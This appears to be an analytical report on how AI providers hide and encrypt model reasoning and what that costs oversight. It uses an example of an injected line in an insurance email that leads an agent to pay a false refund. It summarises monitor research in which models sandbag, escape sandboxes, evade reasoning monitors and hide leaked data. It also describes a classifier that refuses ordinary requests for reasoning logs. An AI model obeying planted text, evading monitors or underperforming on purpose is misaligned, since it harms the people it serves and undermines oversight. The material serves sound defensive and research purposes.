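Suppose the insurer's program has refused the €400 payment, and a claims handler wants the agent to finish the claim properly. The obvious fix is to delete the planted sentence from the email and let the run continue. On Fable 5.2, the next request then fails by default, and retrying does not help. The insurer's developers must either turn on the option to drop reasoning blocks, for that request and every later one, or themselves delete the blocks that follow the edit. On GPT-6.2, the run continues, but without the reasoning that follows the edit. OpenAI warns that the answers can get worse and that the model may use more tokens to repeat earlier work. Anthropic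 warns that dropping blocks can significantly increase the tokens a model produces, and recommends it only as a stopgap.

In this case, though, the insurer should want to lose that reasoning. The model produced it after reading the planted sentence, so it may repeat the instruction or build on it. In its developer documentation, *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic advises anyone who removes injected text to remove every later thinking block as well.

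Under OpenAI's rule, editing an item triggers the check, but deleting a whole item does not by itself. An insurer that deleted the entire email might therefore leave behind encrypted reasoning that still contains the instruction to pay, and nobody at the insurer could read that reasoning to find out. To be safe, the insurer would also have to delete the reasoning that followed the email.

The check does more harm when the correction is small and the run is long. If the policy database returned a wrong figure at step 3 of 80, correcting it in place would remove the model's reasoning from all the later steps, much of which may have been unrelated to that figure.

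Monitoring software can also fail the check if it writes into the conversation. Adding a warning to one turn and removing it later changes the history, which Anthropic lists as a cause of the error. Anthropic offers a beta feature for such warnings, a system message that affects only the current turn but stays in the history. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI providers, suggests that developers run a session with dropping switched on and log every removal to find where their harness edits the history.

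An outside auditor who receives the insurer's saved conversation can read the visible text, but would have to work inside the insurer's account to rerun the agent with its original reasoning. On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a reasoning block works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. OpenAI also removes reasoning when a conversation moves to another organisation.

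### What the developer can still do

The developer can intervene in several ways without changing anything the model has already reasoned about:

- **Clean the email first.** The insurer's program can remove suspicious text before it sends the email to the model. Anthropic also advises developers to send untrusted files only as tool results, so the agent should receive the email from a mailbox tool instead of finding it among the user's own instructions.
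- **Refuse the payment.** A refusal is a new tool result at the end of the conversation, so it doesn't trigger the check.
- **Add a correction.** As Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains, a developer can append a system message at the point where a new instruction should start to apply. With GPT-6 Astra, a developer can even send a correction while the model is still responding. The planted sentence stays in the conversation in both cases, and the model might follow it again.
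- **Take away the refund tool.** Anthropic has a beta feature for removing tools partway through a conversation. On OpenAI's API, the program can leave the list of tools unchanged and restrict which of them the model may call.
- **Go back and start again.** The program can return to the point just before the email, insert a cleaned copy and continue from there. Reasoning from before that point remains valid, so the insurer repeats only the later work.

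Going back is probably the best repair for the false refund, since the run had only just begun. If an agent has worked for hours, the developer has to choose between repeating much of that work, continuing without some of the reasoning, and leaving a known error in the conversation, followed by a correction. But the check does not reduce the developer's ability to block tool calls.

### Why the providers check the history

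Both companies say they want to prevent distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. According to Anthropic, edits helped people do this because changing the conversation before an encrypted block could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. Anthropic describes distillation campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts and warns that the resulting models can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks and weapons development. It started with new accounts because it sees the highest concentration of this abuse there.

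This is a reasonable explanation for a check on edits, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers also have legitimate reasons to make them. But Anthropic gives no figures for how much copying the check prevents, so it is hard for outsiders to compare the benefit with the burden on honest customers.

Providers also have an engineering reason to prefer an unchanged history. When a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its stored work, which is called prompt caching. OpenAI discounts the reused input by up to 95%. xAI, which makes the Grok models, advises developers in *What Breaks Caching* never to edit, remove or reorder earlier messages. But losing the cache only makes a request slower and more expensive. Caching can therefore explain why providers discourage edits, but not why they reject a request or discard the reasoning. Those measures protect the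 secrecy of the reasoning.

### OpenAI's own monitor

OpenAI can also intervene in a developer's run. According to its *Misalignment monitoring*, the company reviews the reasoning and actions of agents on its API for signs that they have misread the user's instructions, for instance when handling sensitive data or making destructive changes. OpenAI announced this monitoring with GPT-6 Astra in September. The monitor can use the model's full reasoning, which the developer never receives.

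The review runs alongside the agent, so the €400 could be gone before OpenAI stops anything. OpenAI can block the conversation only if the insurer's program uses OpenAI's own methods for carrying context from one request to the next. For other requests to its Responses API, it can only send an alert, and the monitor does not cover the older Chat Completions API. OpenAI says its monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work, and it advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

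An alert identifies the request and may give a category of concern, but it does not include a transcript. For customers with zero data retention, the category can also be missing. The insurer might therefore learn that OpenAI had found something worrying in the run that led to the refund, but not be able to read the reasoning that raised the concern.

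## Hidden reasoning: summaries, empty fields and encrypted blocks

OpenAI has withheld the raw reasoning of the models it hosts since its first reasoning model, while Anthropic, Google and xAI used to show some or all of theirs. According to their current guides, customers now get at most a summary, plus an encrypted copy of the reasoning that only the provider can open.

### From o1 to Claude 4

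OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 (*Learning to reason with LLMs*). Simon Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes the company's explanation for hiding the chain of thought. OpenAI hoped to monitor this text one day for signs that a model was manipulating its user, so it did not want to train the model to keep its reasoning polite or compliant. It also did not want users to see reasoning that lacked such training. Its other reasons were user experience and competitive advantage. People using o1 in ChatGPT saw a summary of the reasoning. According to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an essay that argues for wider access, developers using the API saw nothing, although they paid for every token.

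In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek instead showed everyone the full reasoning of its R1 model. Users liked it, and for a few months other companies were fairly open too. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, returned its full thinking. Box's *xAI Grok 3 Mini Beta model card* describes the raw traces of that model, released in April, as accessible.

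This openness began to shrink in May 2025, when Google replaced raw thoughts with summaries in AI Studio, its web tool for developers. It had already removed raw thoughts from the Gemini API. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that business customers complained. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, answered them in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum. He accepted that some uses require the raw text, and said he could easily imagine raw thoughts becoming "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as models do more during their reasoning and people need to trace what happened.

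Anthropic introduced summaries the same month. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4*, a smaller model condensed long traces. This was needed only about 5% of the time because most traces were short enough to show in full. In a statement in Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025), the company said the aim was to keep some visibility for users "while better securing our models". Eighteen months later, summarising is now standard, and Anthropic tells developers that what they see is "never the raw chain of thought".

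### What customers receive now

No display setting on Anthropic's API returns the raw text of Claude's reasoning. If a developer asks for readable thinking, a different model writes a summary, which Claude does not receive. On Claude 5 and later models, and on Opus 4.7 and 4.8, the field for this summary is empty unless the developer changes the setting. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models return a summary by default, and its first few lines are more detailed than the rest.

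OpenAI also returns a summary only when the customer requests one, and it may first require the customer to verify its organisation. Google's *Gemini thinking*, a guide to models up to Gemini 3.5, likewise says that developers receive only the final output until they turn summaries on. xAI is slightly more forthcoming. In its *Reasoning*, updated on 23 November 2026, the sample code for grok-4.7 prints a summary without setting any option for it.

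| Provider | Readable reasoning by default | With the right setting | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 5 and later | None | Summary | In each thinking block |
| OpenAI | None | Summary, on models that support it | In responses that OpenAI does not store |
| Google, up to Gemini 3.5 | None | Summary | In each thought step |
| xAI, grok-4.7 | Summary, judging by the sample code | Summary | In each reply from its Responses API |

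In the refund example, a simplified reply from Claude with summaries turned on might look like this. The summary is invented and the encrypted string is shortened.

```json
{ "type": "thinking",
  "thinking": "The policy excludes this phone, but the email reports a manager's approval. Paying the refund.",
  "signature": "Hq7Zt2mV..." },
{ "type": "tool_use",
  "name": "pay_refund",
  "input": { "amount_eur": 400 } }
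```

With the default setting, the insurer would receive this instead:

```json
{ "type": "thinking",
  "thinking": "",
  "signature": "Hq7Zt2mV..." },
{ "type": "tool_use",
  "name": "pay_refund",
  "input": { "amount_eur": 400 } }
```

Claude has reasoned just as much in the second case, and Anthropic charges the same for it. But only the first reply would lead an investigator to look for a false approval in the email. The setting applies to each request, so turning summaries on after the loss would not fill in the earlier empty field.

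The empty field is therefore a default limit, which a careful developer can remove before the first run. OpenAI's verification requirement is closer to a contractual limit, and only the missing raw reasoning text is a technical one.

### How an encrypted reasoning block works

The long string in both replies is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Anthropic calls the field a signature, although it carries the whole text and not just a proof of where it came from. A block makes a round trip during the refund run:

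1. Claude reads the email and reasons about it on Anthropic's servers, then requests the customer's policy.
2. Anthropic encrypts the reasoning and puts it in the reply, next to the tool call.
3. The insurer's program stores the block and looks up the policy.
4. The program sends back the conversation, with the block unchanged and the policy added.
5. Anthropic's server decrypts the block, checks that Claude produced it, and puts the original reasoning back into the model's context.
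6. Claude continues from there, and its next piece of reasoning comes back in a new block.

For the models and accounts described in the previous section, Anthropic also checks at step 5 whether the earlier conversation has changed. If the insurer writes its own text into an empty thinking field before step 4, the server ignores that text.

Providers send customers encrypted reasoning so that the customers' programs can send it back, the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. These programs often resend the whole conversation with each request, and the model works better if that includes its own reasoning. Encryption lets customers store the reasoning without being able to read it, and Green found that any change he made to a block produced an error.

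OpenAI follows this logic closely. If it stores a response, the next request can refer to it. If the customer has turned storage off or has zero data retention, OpenAI includes the encrypted reasoning in the reply by default. xAI used to send encrypted reasoning only on request, but with grok-4.7 it does so every time. In an example in xAI's *Generate Text*, a user asks an earlier Grok model how big the universe is. The model answers "42", and the reply includes an empty summary and more than a thousand characters of encrypted reasoning.

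If the insurer has zero data retention, the provider discards its own copy after answering. The insurer may then hold the only surviving record of why the agent paid, in a form that only the provider can open.

Some models cannot use reasoning blocks from other models, even those from the same provider. Anthropic lets Claude Fable 5.2 read reasoning from Opus 5.5, but not the reverse. OpenAI removes reasoning when a conversation moves to another model family or to a less capable model in the same family, and calls this a safeguard against distillation. An insurer that starts a claim on an expensive model and finishes it on a cheaper one therefore loses the earlier reasoning, including anything it contained about the email.

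All four companies charge for the full trace, however much of it the customer can read, because the model had to generate every token. In one sample response in Google's guide, the model used 297 tokens for thinking and 171 for the answer, so almost two thirds of the tokens charged as output were hidden. Anthropic can charge for the same reasoning again, because most current Claude models keep it in the conversation, where it counts as input on later requests. OpenAI warns that a model can reach its token limit while it is still reasoning, in which case the customer pays but gets no visible answer.

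Charging for the computation is reasonable, but customers have to trust the count of reasoning tokens on the bill because they can't compare it with the reasoning text. A later section covers what outsiders can check.

### How far a summary can serve as a record

Summaries are easy to mistake for the reasoning itself. OpenAI's and xAI's sample summaries are written in the first person and present tense, as if the model were thinking aloud. In one OpenAI sample, the model names the capital of France in a six-word answer, while the summary runs to about 70 words and includes a thought about adding some of the city's charm. An auditor who found a summary like this in a log would need to know that another model may have written it.

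Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of Claude's thinking. That may well be true most of the time, but customers can't test it without the original. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* pointed out in 2025 that no tools existed for assessing how faithfully summaries reflected the full text. In the refund case, a summary that read "checked the policy and processed the claim" would describe most of the work fairly but omit the one sentence the insurer needed.

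Some reasoning never appears in the summary. Anthropic's systems can redact parts of it for safety. They then return a separate type of block with encrypted data and no readable text, even if the developer has asked for summaries. Google notes that thoughts that are images may have no text summary. A monitor that relies on summaries will probably be weakest in these unusual cases.

Summaries also go missing for more ordinary reasons. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reported an o3 response with 12 empty summaries. Another found that using the web search tool broke summaries on o3, and that GPT-5 returned at least half of them once he had set the summary option to "auto". OpenAI's representative answered that omissions were "known and expected" under some conditions, particularly when a request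 included tools. OpenAI had improved the process for GPT-5, but when someone asked about GPT-5.2, it again described occasional empty summaries as expected.

OpenAI suggested leaving out the tools. That might help a developer who wants a maths answer explained, but the refund agent can't look up policies or pay anyone without them. So the summaries were least reliable in runs like this, where a wrong decision has immediate consequences.

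A second fault affected customers who had chosen short summaries. JD42 reported in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* that the "concise" setting had begun to return nothing, while "auto" and "detailed" still worked. A forum member who investigated saw the same fault on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. Google's customers have had similar trouble. *Missing Gemini thought summaries* reports that Gemini 3 Pro stopped returning summaries for requests that had previously produced them, although they still arrived when the developer streamed the response.

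These complaints are about older models, and none of the threads gives a failure rate, but they do show why summaries are hard to use as evidence. An OpenAI or Google summary can be empty because the setting is off, because the task was too simple to need one, or because something went wrong, and the log may not show which. Anthropic's format is clearer on one point, because the reply contains no thinking block if Claude skips thinking. An empty block therefore usually means that Claude did reason but the customer did not receive the reasoning.

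Anthropic also offers readable progress updates, which newer Claude models can write between tool calls. These describe, for the person watching, what the agent has just found and what it will do next. Anthropic distinguishes the updates from reasoning, and the customer gets only a summary of each one. Claude may skip any update and writes fewer in long chains of tool calls. With full summaries on, a developer can't tell a progress update from a summary of the reasoning. In the refund run, "policy checked, now issuing the refund" would be adequate as a progress update, but it would be poor evidence of why the agent made the payment.

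### Requests for reasoning that Claude refuses

An insurer that receives empty thinking fields might instruct Claude to write its reasoning in the answer instead. On several recent Claude models, this can trigger a safety classifier, which stops the request under the category "reasoning_extraction".

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the usual causes, including a scratchpad that the model must fill in before it answers, a field called "reasoning" or "trace" in structured output or a tool's input, and a running log of the model's thoughts. The wording may be in an old system prompt or tool description written for another model. Many developers added such fields to keep a record of decisions, so an insurer could trigger this rule without intending to copy anything.

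For most kinds of refusal, Anthropic recommends another model that can take over the request. For this kind, it recommends none and tells developers to change the prompt. It also bills for these refusals even if the model has produced no output. Its stated reason is that it measures few false positives in this category, but it does not give the figures on that page.

According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the refusal arrives as a successful response rather than an error, so monitoring that only counts errors will miss it. If the insurer's agent began refusing after an update, the first sign might be a backlog of unprocessed claims.

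Anthropic still allows developers to ask for a short explanation of an answer, the evidence behind it, or a summary of the actions Claude took. The insurer could require the refund tool's input to include the policy clause that justifies the payment. In some ways this is a better control than a copy of the reasoning, because the insurer's program can check the clause against the policy before paying. In the false refund, Claude would have to cite a clause that does not cover the phone, or cite the manager's approval, which somebody could check. But Claude writes this explanation for the insurer, and the explanation may leave out what influenced the decision.

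### The reasons for withholding it

Providers say they hide reasoning mainly to prevent distillation, which is also the reason they give for checking edited conversations. A reasoning trace contains the working as well as the answer, so a smaller model trained on many traces can learn how the stronger model solves problems. Anthropic says that copying campaigns especially target this reasoning.

The concern is credible, but secrecy has been only a partial defence. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from launch and later accused DeepSeek of distilling its models to build R1. If the accusation is right, either the visible answers were worth copying on their own or the reasoning was not hidden well enough. According to an update to Green's post, researchers showed in August 2026 that the encryption did not keep reasoning traces private. Anthropic and OpenAI have since tightened their rules. Even if copying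 remains possible, making it slower and more expensive has some value.

Distillation is also partly a commercial concern. In 2024, OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding its models' reasoning. A company is entitled to protect an expensive product, but a regulator weighing the loss of oversight might care less about a provider's market position than about the risk that somebody copies a model and removes its safeguards.

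Anthropic also says that summaries prevent misuse, but its guide doesn't explain what kind. It may mean distillation again, or the risk that a model's reasoning may contain some dangerous details even when the model refuses a dangerous request. The second risk is a good reason to filter what the public sees, but a weaker reason to filter what an insurer can read about how its own agent handled a phone claim.

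OpenAI's point about unfiltered content implies that good monitoring depends on keeping the traces secret. If customers read every trace, the provider would be under pressure to train away anything rude, alarming or embarrassing. The model might then learn to leave such thoughts out of the text while still acting on them, which would make the trace a worse guide to its behaviour for everyone, including the provider. This is a serious argument against showing raw reasoning in a consumer app. It is weaker against showing a few traces to an auditor bound by confidentiality, but it still applies, because a provider that expects its model's reasoning to be used in court also has a motive to tidy it.

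Speed explains why Anthropic leaves the thinking field empty, but not why providers withhold the raw reasoning. When Anthropic omits the summary, it doesn't have to stream any thinking text, so the visible answer starts sooner. That is a sensible default for a customer-service chat. But Anthropic says summaries add little delay, and a provider could send the raw text to a log after the answer, when nobody is waiting. Similarly, Google's remark that very few people read thoughts in the Gemini app is a reason to hide them in the app, but Kilpatrick accepted that developers' needs were different.

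Anthropic says encryption also benefits privacy, because thinking can contain private information and a leaked transcript exposes less of it if the thinking is unreadable. The benefit to the insurer is modest, because the same transcript already contains the claimant's email and policy in plain text, so the insurer has to protect the file anyway.

### Access under contract, for audit only

Most of these reasons are about showing reasoning to anyone with an account, and they look weaker if access is narrower. Suppose the insurer's contract let a named auditor read the full traces of disputed runs but banned using them for training. Distillation at the scale Anthropic describes involves thousands of fake accounts. The auditor would be a known person who needed one trace for the false refund and perhaps a few hundred for a yearly review. So few traces, mostly about phone claims, would be of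 little use for copying a model.

The encrypted blocks would make this fairly easy to arrange. The insurer already stores them, so it could send the disputed ones back months later, and the provider could decrypt them for the auditor even if the provider had kept no copy. The provider would have to keep the old keys, and it could let the auditor read the text on the provider's systems without releasing a file. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* proposes graduated access along these lines, with full traces for businesses that use AI in critical work, sufficient data for safety researchers, and auditable records for regulators.

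Audit access would not help an insurer that wants to catch bad payments as they happen. The insurer would need the reasoning from every run within seconds, and sending such streams to thousands of customers would supply the traces that someone trying to copy the model wants. A provider could run the customer's monitor on its own servers and return only a warning, as OpenAI's misalignment monitoring already does in a limited way, but the customer would then have to trust the provider's reading of the text. Contract access therefore seems to be a good way to address providers' concerns in investigations, but not in live monitoring.

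When Anthropic introduced reasoning summaries in May 2025, it invited customers who needed raw reasoning for advanced prompt engineering to ask its sales team about a "Developer Mode". In October 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* still referred customers to sales in the rare cases where they needed the full reasoning output of Claude 4 models. AWS's *Extended thinking*, in a version from January 2026, told Amazon Bedrock users to contact their account team.

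The section on summaries in Anthropic's current guide no longer includes that offer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave full text to everyone, no longer appears in the guide's table of models. OpenAI's guide states that the company does not expose raw reasoning tokens and mentions no exception for large customers. Google's and xAI's guides don't describe one either. Private agreements may still exist, since companies do not publish all their contracts. But these four companies advertise no way to get full traces from their hosted models, so buyers should plan on not having them.

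### gpt-oss, where the deployer reads everything

In August 2025, OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models, whose reasoning the deployer can read. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) explains that the raw reasoning is meant for analysis and safety research by whoever runs the model. The guide also says that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer raw reasoning for the time being.

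Armin Ronacher, a software developer, shows in *What Is Reasoning* that gpt-oss writes its reasoning as plain text in a marked section before the answer. The software around the model uses the markers to send the reasoning and the answer to different places. In OpenAI's recommended format for developers, a reasoning item can hold both a summary and the raw text, so a deployer can check one against the other, which customers of the hosted models can't do.

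Deployers can read the raw reasoning, but OpenAI tells them not to show it to end users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal the deployer's own instructions to the model. It recommends showing a summary instead, written by a second model that also blocks harmful material, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT. OpenAI evidently thinks deployers can handle unfiltered reasoning responsibly. This weakens the case for withholding the hosted models' traces from business customers because the content is unfiltered. It does not weaken the argument about distillation, since anyone can already copy a model whose weights are public.

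For the refund agent, the insurer could save the raw text at step 5 and have another program read it before any money moves. If the agent had written that the policy did not cover the phone but a manager had approved the payment, the program could hold the €400 and ask the manager. But OpenAI's instructions are to drop old reasoning from the conversation after the model has given a final answer, so a team that logged only the current conversation would lose the evidence. The logs would also contain unfiltered text about real claimants, and the insurer would have to decide who may read them and for how long.

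VentureBeat describes businesses as choosing between a top-performing but opaque model and a more transparent one. If an open-weight model handles phone claims well enough, an insurer mainly needs engineering work and hardware to get that transparency. If only a closed model can do the job, the insurer has to decide whether its own records of the email, the policy and the tool calls are enough to explain a bad payment without the reasoning that led to it.

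## What a monitor loses without the reasoning, and who still has it

An insurer that can't read its agent's reasoning can still use a monitor, usually a second language model, that reads the record of each run and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. Researchers can measure how much the reasoning helps by showing the same monitor the same runs with and without it.

### How the tests work

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI released a suite of tests for this purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model that September, describes the method and gives newer results. In each test, one model carries out a task and a monitor answers a question about what the model did. The researchers vary what the monitor reads.

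| Monitor | What it reads | Who could run it on a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | The task's inputs and the reasoning trace | The provider |
| Actions only | The inputs, tool calls, tool results and answers | The provider, and a deployer that logs its own runs |
| Full record | All of these | The provider |

In some tests, the researchers change something in the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer. Other tests use tasks with only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In a third kind, the monitor predicts something that the researchers can check separately, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The false refund is most like the tests with hints, because the insurer wants to know whether the planted line influenced the payment.

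A model's answers vary by chance, so one changed answer proves little. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies the suite to another model, describes sampling 30 responses with the change and 30 without it. The testers score the monitor on different responses from the ones they used to find where the change had an effect, because reusing those would favour effects that chance had exaggerated.

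The score rewards a monitor for catching bad runs and for leaving good ones alone. In its simplest form, which *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) gives as a geometric mean, its square is the product of two rates:

g-mean² = share of bad runs flagged × share of good runs not flagged

A monitor that flags 90% of bad runs and passes 90% of good ones scores 0.81. One that flags every run catches all the bad ones but scores zero, because it passes none of the good ones.

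### What the reasoning adds

On average across the suite, the monitor did substantially better when it could read the reasoning than when it could see only actions. The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, and it watched runs by Astra and by GPT-5.6 Sol itself. Detection generally improves as the reasoning gets longer, so OpenAI plots the scores against reasoning length, and there is no single figure for the improvement.

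*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in models that pass text through the same layers several times. The researchers put a cue in the question and asked the model to explain its answer briefly. In several examples from a small model, the explanation left out the cue, even though the reasoning openly described using it. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

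How much a monitor loses without the reasoning depends on the kind of misbehaviour. Deleting a database looks alarming whatever the motive, and OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor could flag many highly destructive acts from the actions alone. Actions are much weaker evidence when misbehaviour looks like an honest mistake. If a model does poorly on a safety test, for instance, its answers don't show whether it failed on purpose.

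In the original refund example, a monitor that cannot see the reasoning has a good chance of catching the improper refund, because the insurer's log contains the email, the policy and the payment, and the policy plainly excludes the phone. The reasoning would matter more if the policy left room for judgement and the planted line tipped the decision, because the refund would then look defensible in the log.

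Reading the reasoning can also cause false alarms. In one set of coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes tried a shortcut and then removed it. The monitor flagged some of these runs even though the finished work was honest.

Astra's reasoning is a less useful source for monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI found that monitors reading Astra's reasoning did worse at most trace lengths, mainly because Astra writes shorter traces and sometimes almost none. In tests on destructive actions and on health questions that included a patient's opinion, monitors still did worse when the traces were long. The added material changed Astra's answers, but Astra gave a reason in the trace that looked independent of it. A refund agent that behaved this way might write a plausible reading of the policy and never mention the email's claim about a manager.

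Monitors that could see only actions did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of this difference reflects a real improvement, since Astra's answers in some tests more often acknowledged what had influenced them. But in another test, where both models secretly leaked the same confidential figures, Astra was easier to catch because it usually hid them in conspicuous encoded comments, while GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image captions.

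### When a model has orders to hide

OpenAI also instructed Astra to misbehave, in some cases secretly, and removed those instructions from the record before the monitor read it. The results show how much a monitor can lose by relying on the reasoning alone.

| What Astra had to do | Monitor with reasoning only | Monitor with the full record |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a planted target, with no mention of monitoring | Caught 100% | Caught 100% |
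| The same, after learning that a monitor reads its reasoning | Caught substantially fewer | Caught 100% |
| Escape a sandbox and disable a monitoring process | Missed some, especially at low reasoning effort | Missed none |
| Fail a knowledge test on purpose and evade detection | Caught under 11% | Caught close to none |
| Fail coding tasks on purpose and evade detection | Caught none | Caught 2.1% |

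For the two tests of deliberate failure, the last column refers to the first layer of OpenAI's general production monitor. The reasoning-only monitor on the knowledge test instead looked specifically for deliberate failure, and it caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases.

Astra attacked the planted target because OpenAI told it to, but in the second row, nobody told it to hide its reasoning. A message saying that a monitor would read the reasoning was enough to make Astra write much less of it, and some successful attacks at the highest effort levels contained no reasoning.

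These conditions are extreme, and a claims agent is unlikely to have orders to deceive its monitor. The results still give a deployer a good reason to keep complete records of tool calls. When the misbehaviour was an action, such as an attack, the record of actions made up for what the model left out of its reasoning, but neither the record nor the reasoning helped much when the misbehaviour was a wrong answer.

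### Monitors that read summaries

None of these monitors read a reasoning summary, which is the most that customers of the large closed models normally get. Published tests of monitors that read summaries are hard to find, if any exist. A buyer therefore can't tell whether such a monitor would do nearly as well as one that reads full traces or hardly better than one that sees only actions.

In one coding test, Astra described a forbidden workaround as ordinary code organisation, and the monitor missed more of the cheating even though it had the full trace. A summary would probably repeat the mild description and omit the details that revealed the cheating. But long traces contain a lot of routine working, and a good summary might make the important decision easier for staff to find.

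Missing summaries are a more immediate problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, evaluated Astra before its release. OpenAI reports that up to 80% of reasoning summaries were missing when the institute ran long simulated cyberattacks through the user API. The institute had intended to monitor summaries during its cyber evaluations, so the omissions affect it as well as ordinary customers.

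An insurer could run part of the missing experiment itself by sending its agent test emails with planted instructions, then comparing a monitor that reads actions and summaries with one that reads only actions. This would show whether the summaries help, but not how much they leave out. OpenAI could measure that by adding a monitor with summaries to its existing tests, which should take fairly little work because it already has software that writes the summaries.

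### How far a full trace can be trusted

A trace can help a monitor even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its decision. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes monitorability (whether a monitor can use the trace to detect dangerous actions) from faithfulness (whether the trace reflects the model's actual reasoning). If the refund agent writes "the manager approved this, so I'll pay", a monitor can stop the payment whether or not that sentence describes the real cause. An investigator trying to explain the payment months later depends much more on faithfulness.

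Training can make reasoning traces less reliable as evidence. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) describes a March 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that models trained against a monitor of their reasoning kept cheating but learned to conceal it in their traces. This supports the providers' argument that public pressure to tidy raw reasoning could make it less useful.

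Models can also work through part of a problem without writing it down. Baherwani and colleagues gave 13 models simple problems and told them to answer immediately, without reasoning. The researchers then inserted irrelevant filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, before the answer. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. Several other models did not improve.

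The paper gives the largest improvement as 13 percentage points, although Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on arithmetic. Opus 4.6 doesn't accept prefilled answers, so the researchers could not insert the filler in the same way, and they warn that selection effects may have distorted its result.

In a further test, Opus 4.5 had to reply "N/A" whenever the product of two numbers was odd, so it had to work out whether the product was odd before writing an answer. It followed the rule in 44.5% of the relevant cases with filler, compared with 33.5% without, but none of the extra work was written down for a monitor to read.

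The tasks were artificial, and written reasoning helped far more than filler. The researchers don't claim that filler would let a model evade a monitor in realistic conditions. They also found that some of filler's benefit can remain when the filler can't draw on the question, so extra calculation may not explain all of it. But the experiment shows that an empty trace doesn't prove the model considered nothing.

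Newer models can do more without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute tested models on maths problems without written reasoning, rating each problem by how long it would take a person. According to OpenAI, the results show that Astra can solve 30.9-minute problems half the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol can do the same for 3.6-minute problems. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. A person needs much less than half an hour to decide whether to believe a line in an email, so a model like Astra may be able to make that decision without writing any reasoning for a monitor to read.

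Longer reasoning is harder to hide. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve maths problems that needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output while it did programming work. A monitor with the full record always detected this. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary text.

Models also have limited control over what they write in their traces. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, tested 13 models with instructions about the trace itself, such as avoiding a certain word or using only lowercase letters. No model complied more than 15.4% of the time. GPT-5.2, told not to use the word "XOR", wrote that it had broken the rule and then used the word four more times.

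About six months later, OpenAI reported results that undercut that reassurance. In traces of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra complied with instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. When OpenAI told Astra not to think about a history question, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its trace and still answered correctly. The earlier scores covered a wider range of tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with these, but the three models' scores can be compared with each other.

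A model that can control its reasoning trace may still be unable to evade a monitor. For example, it might write in capitals on request but still reveal why it made a payment. Across 12 models, *The First Few Tokens Matter* found that the relationship between control and monitorability varied with the instruction and the test.

### An example with 10,000 runs

Suppose the insurer's agent handles 10,000 claims, and in 20 of them (0.2%) a planted line changes a decision that the policy leaves open. That share and the detection rates below are hypothetical. For comparison, OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and found serious flags in 0.063% of them for Astra and 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

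| | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Without reasoning, more sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs flagged | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Good runs flagged | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Bad runs caught, out of 20 | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| False alarms, from 9,980 good runs | 100 | 100 | 998 |
| Alarms for staff to read | 116 | 108 | 1,014 |
| Real problems among the alarms | 1 in 7 | 1 in 14 | 1 in 63 |
| Reading time, at 10 minutes each | 19 hours | 18 hours | 169 hours |
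| g-mean² | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

At the same rate of false alarms, the monitor without reasoning creates almost as much work as the one with it but catches half as many bad refunds. The insurer can make it more sensitive, but staff then have to read almost nine times as many alarms. At €40 an hour, this would cost about €6,760, more than the €6,400 total for the 16 refunds of €400.

The scores in the last row reflect little of this difference because the formula gives the two rates equal weight. The monitor with reasoning scores 0.79, and the more sensitive one without it scores 0.72. In the insurer's work, good runs outnumber bad ones by 499 to 1, so even a modest rise in the false alarm rate adds more false alarms than there are bad runs. A small difference between published scores can therefore mean a large difference in staff time.

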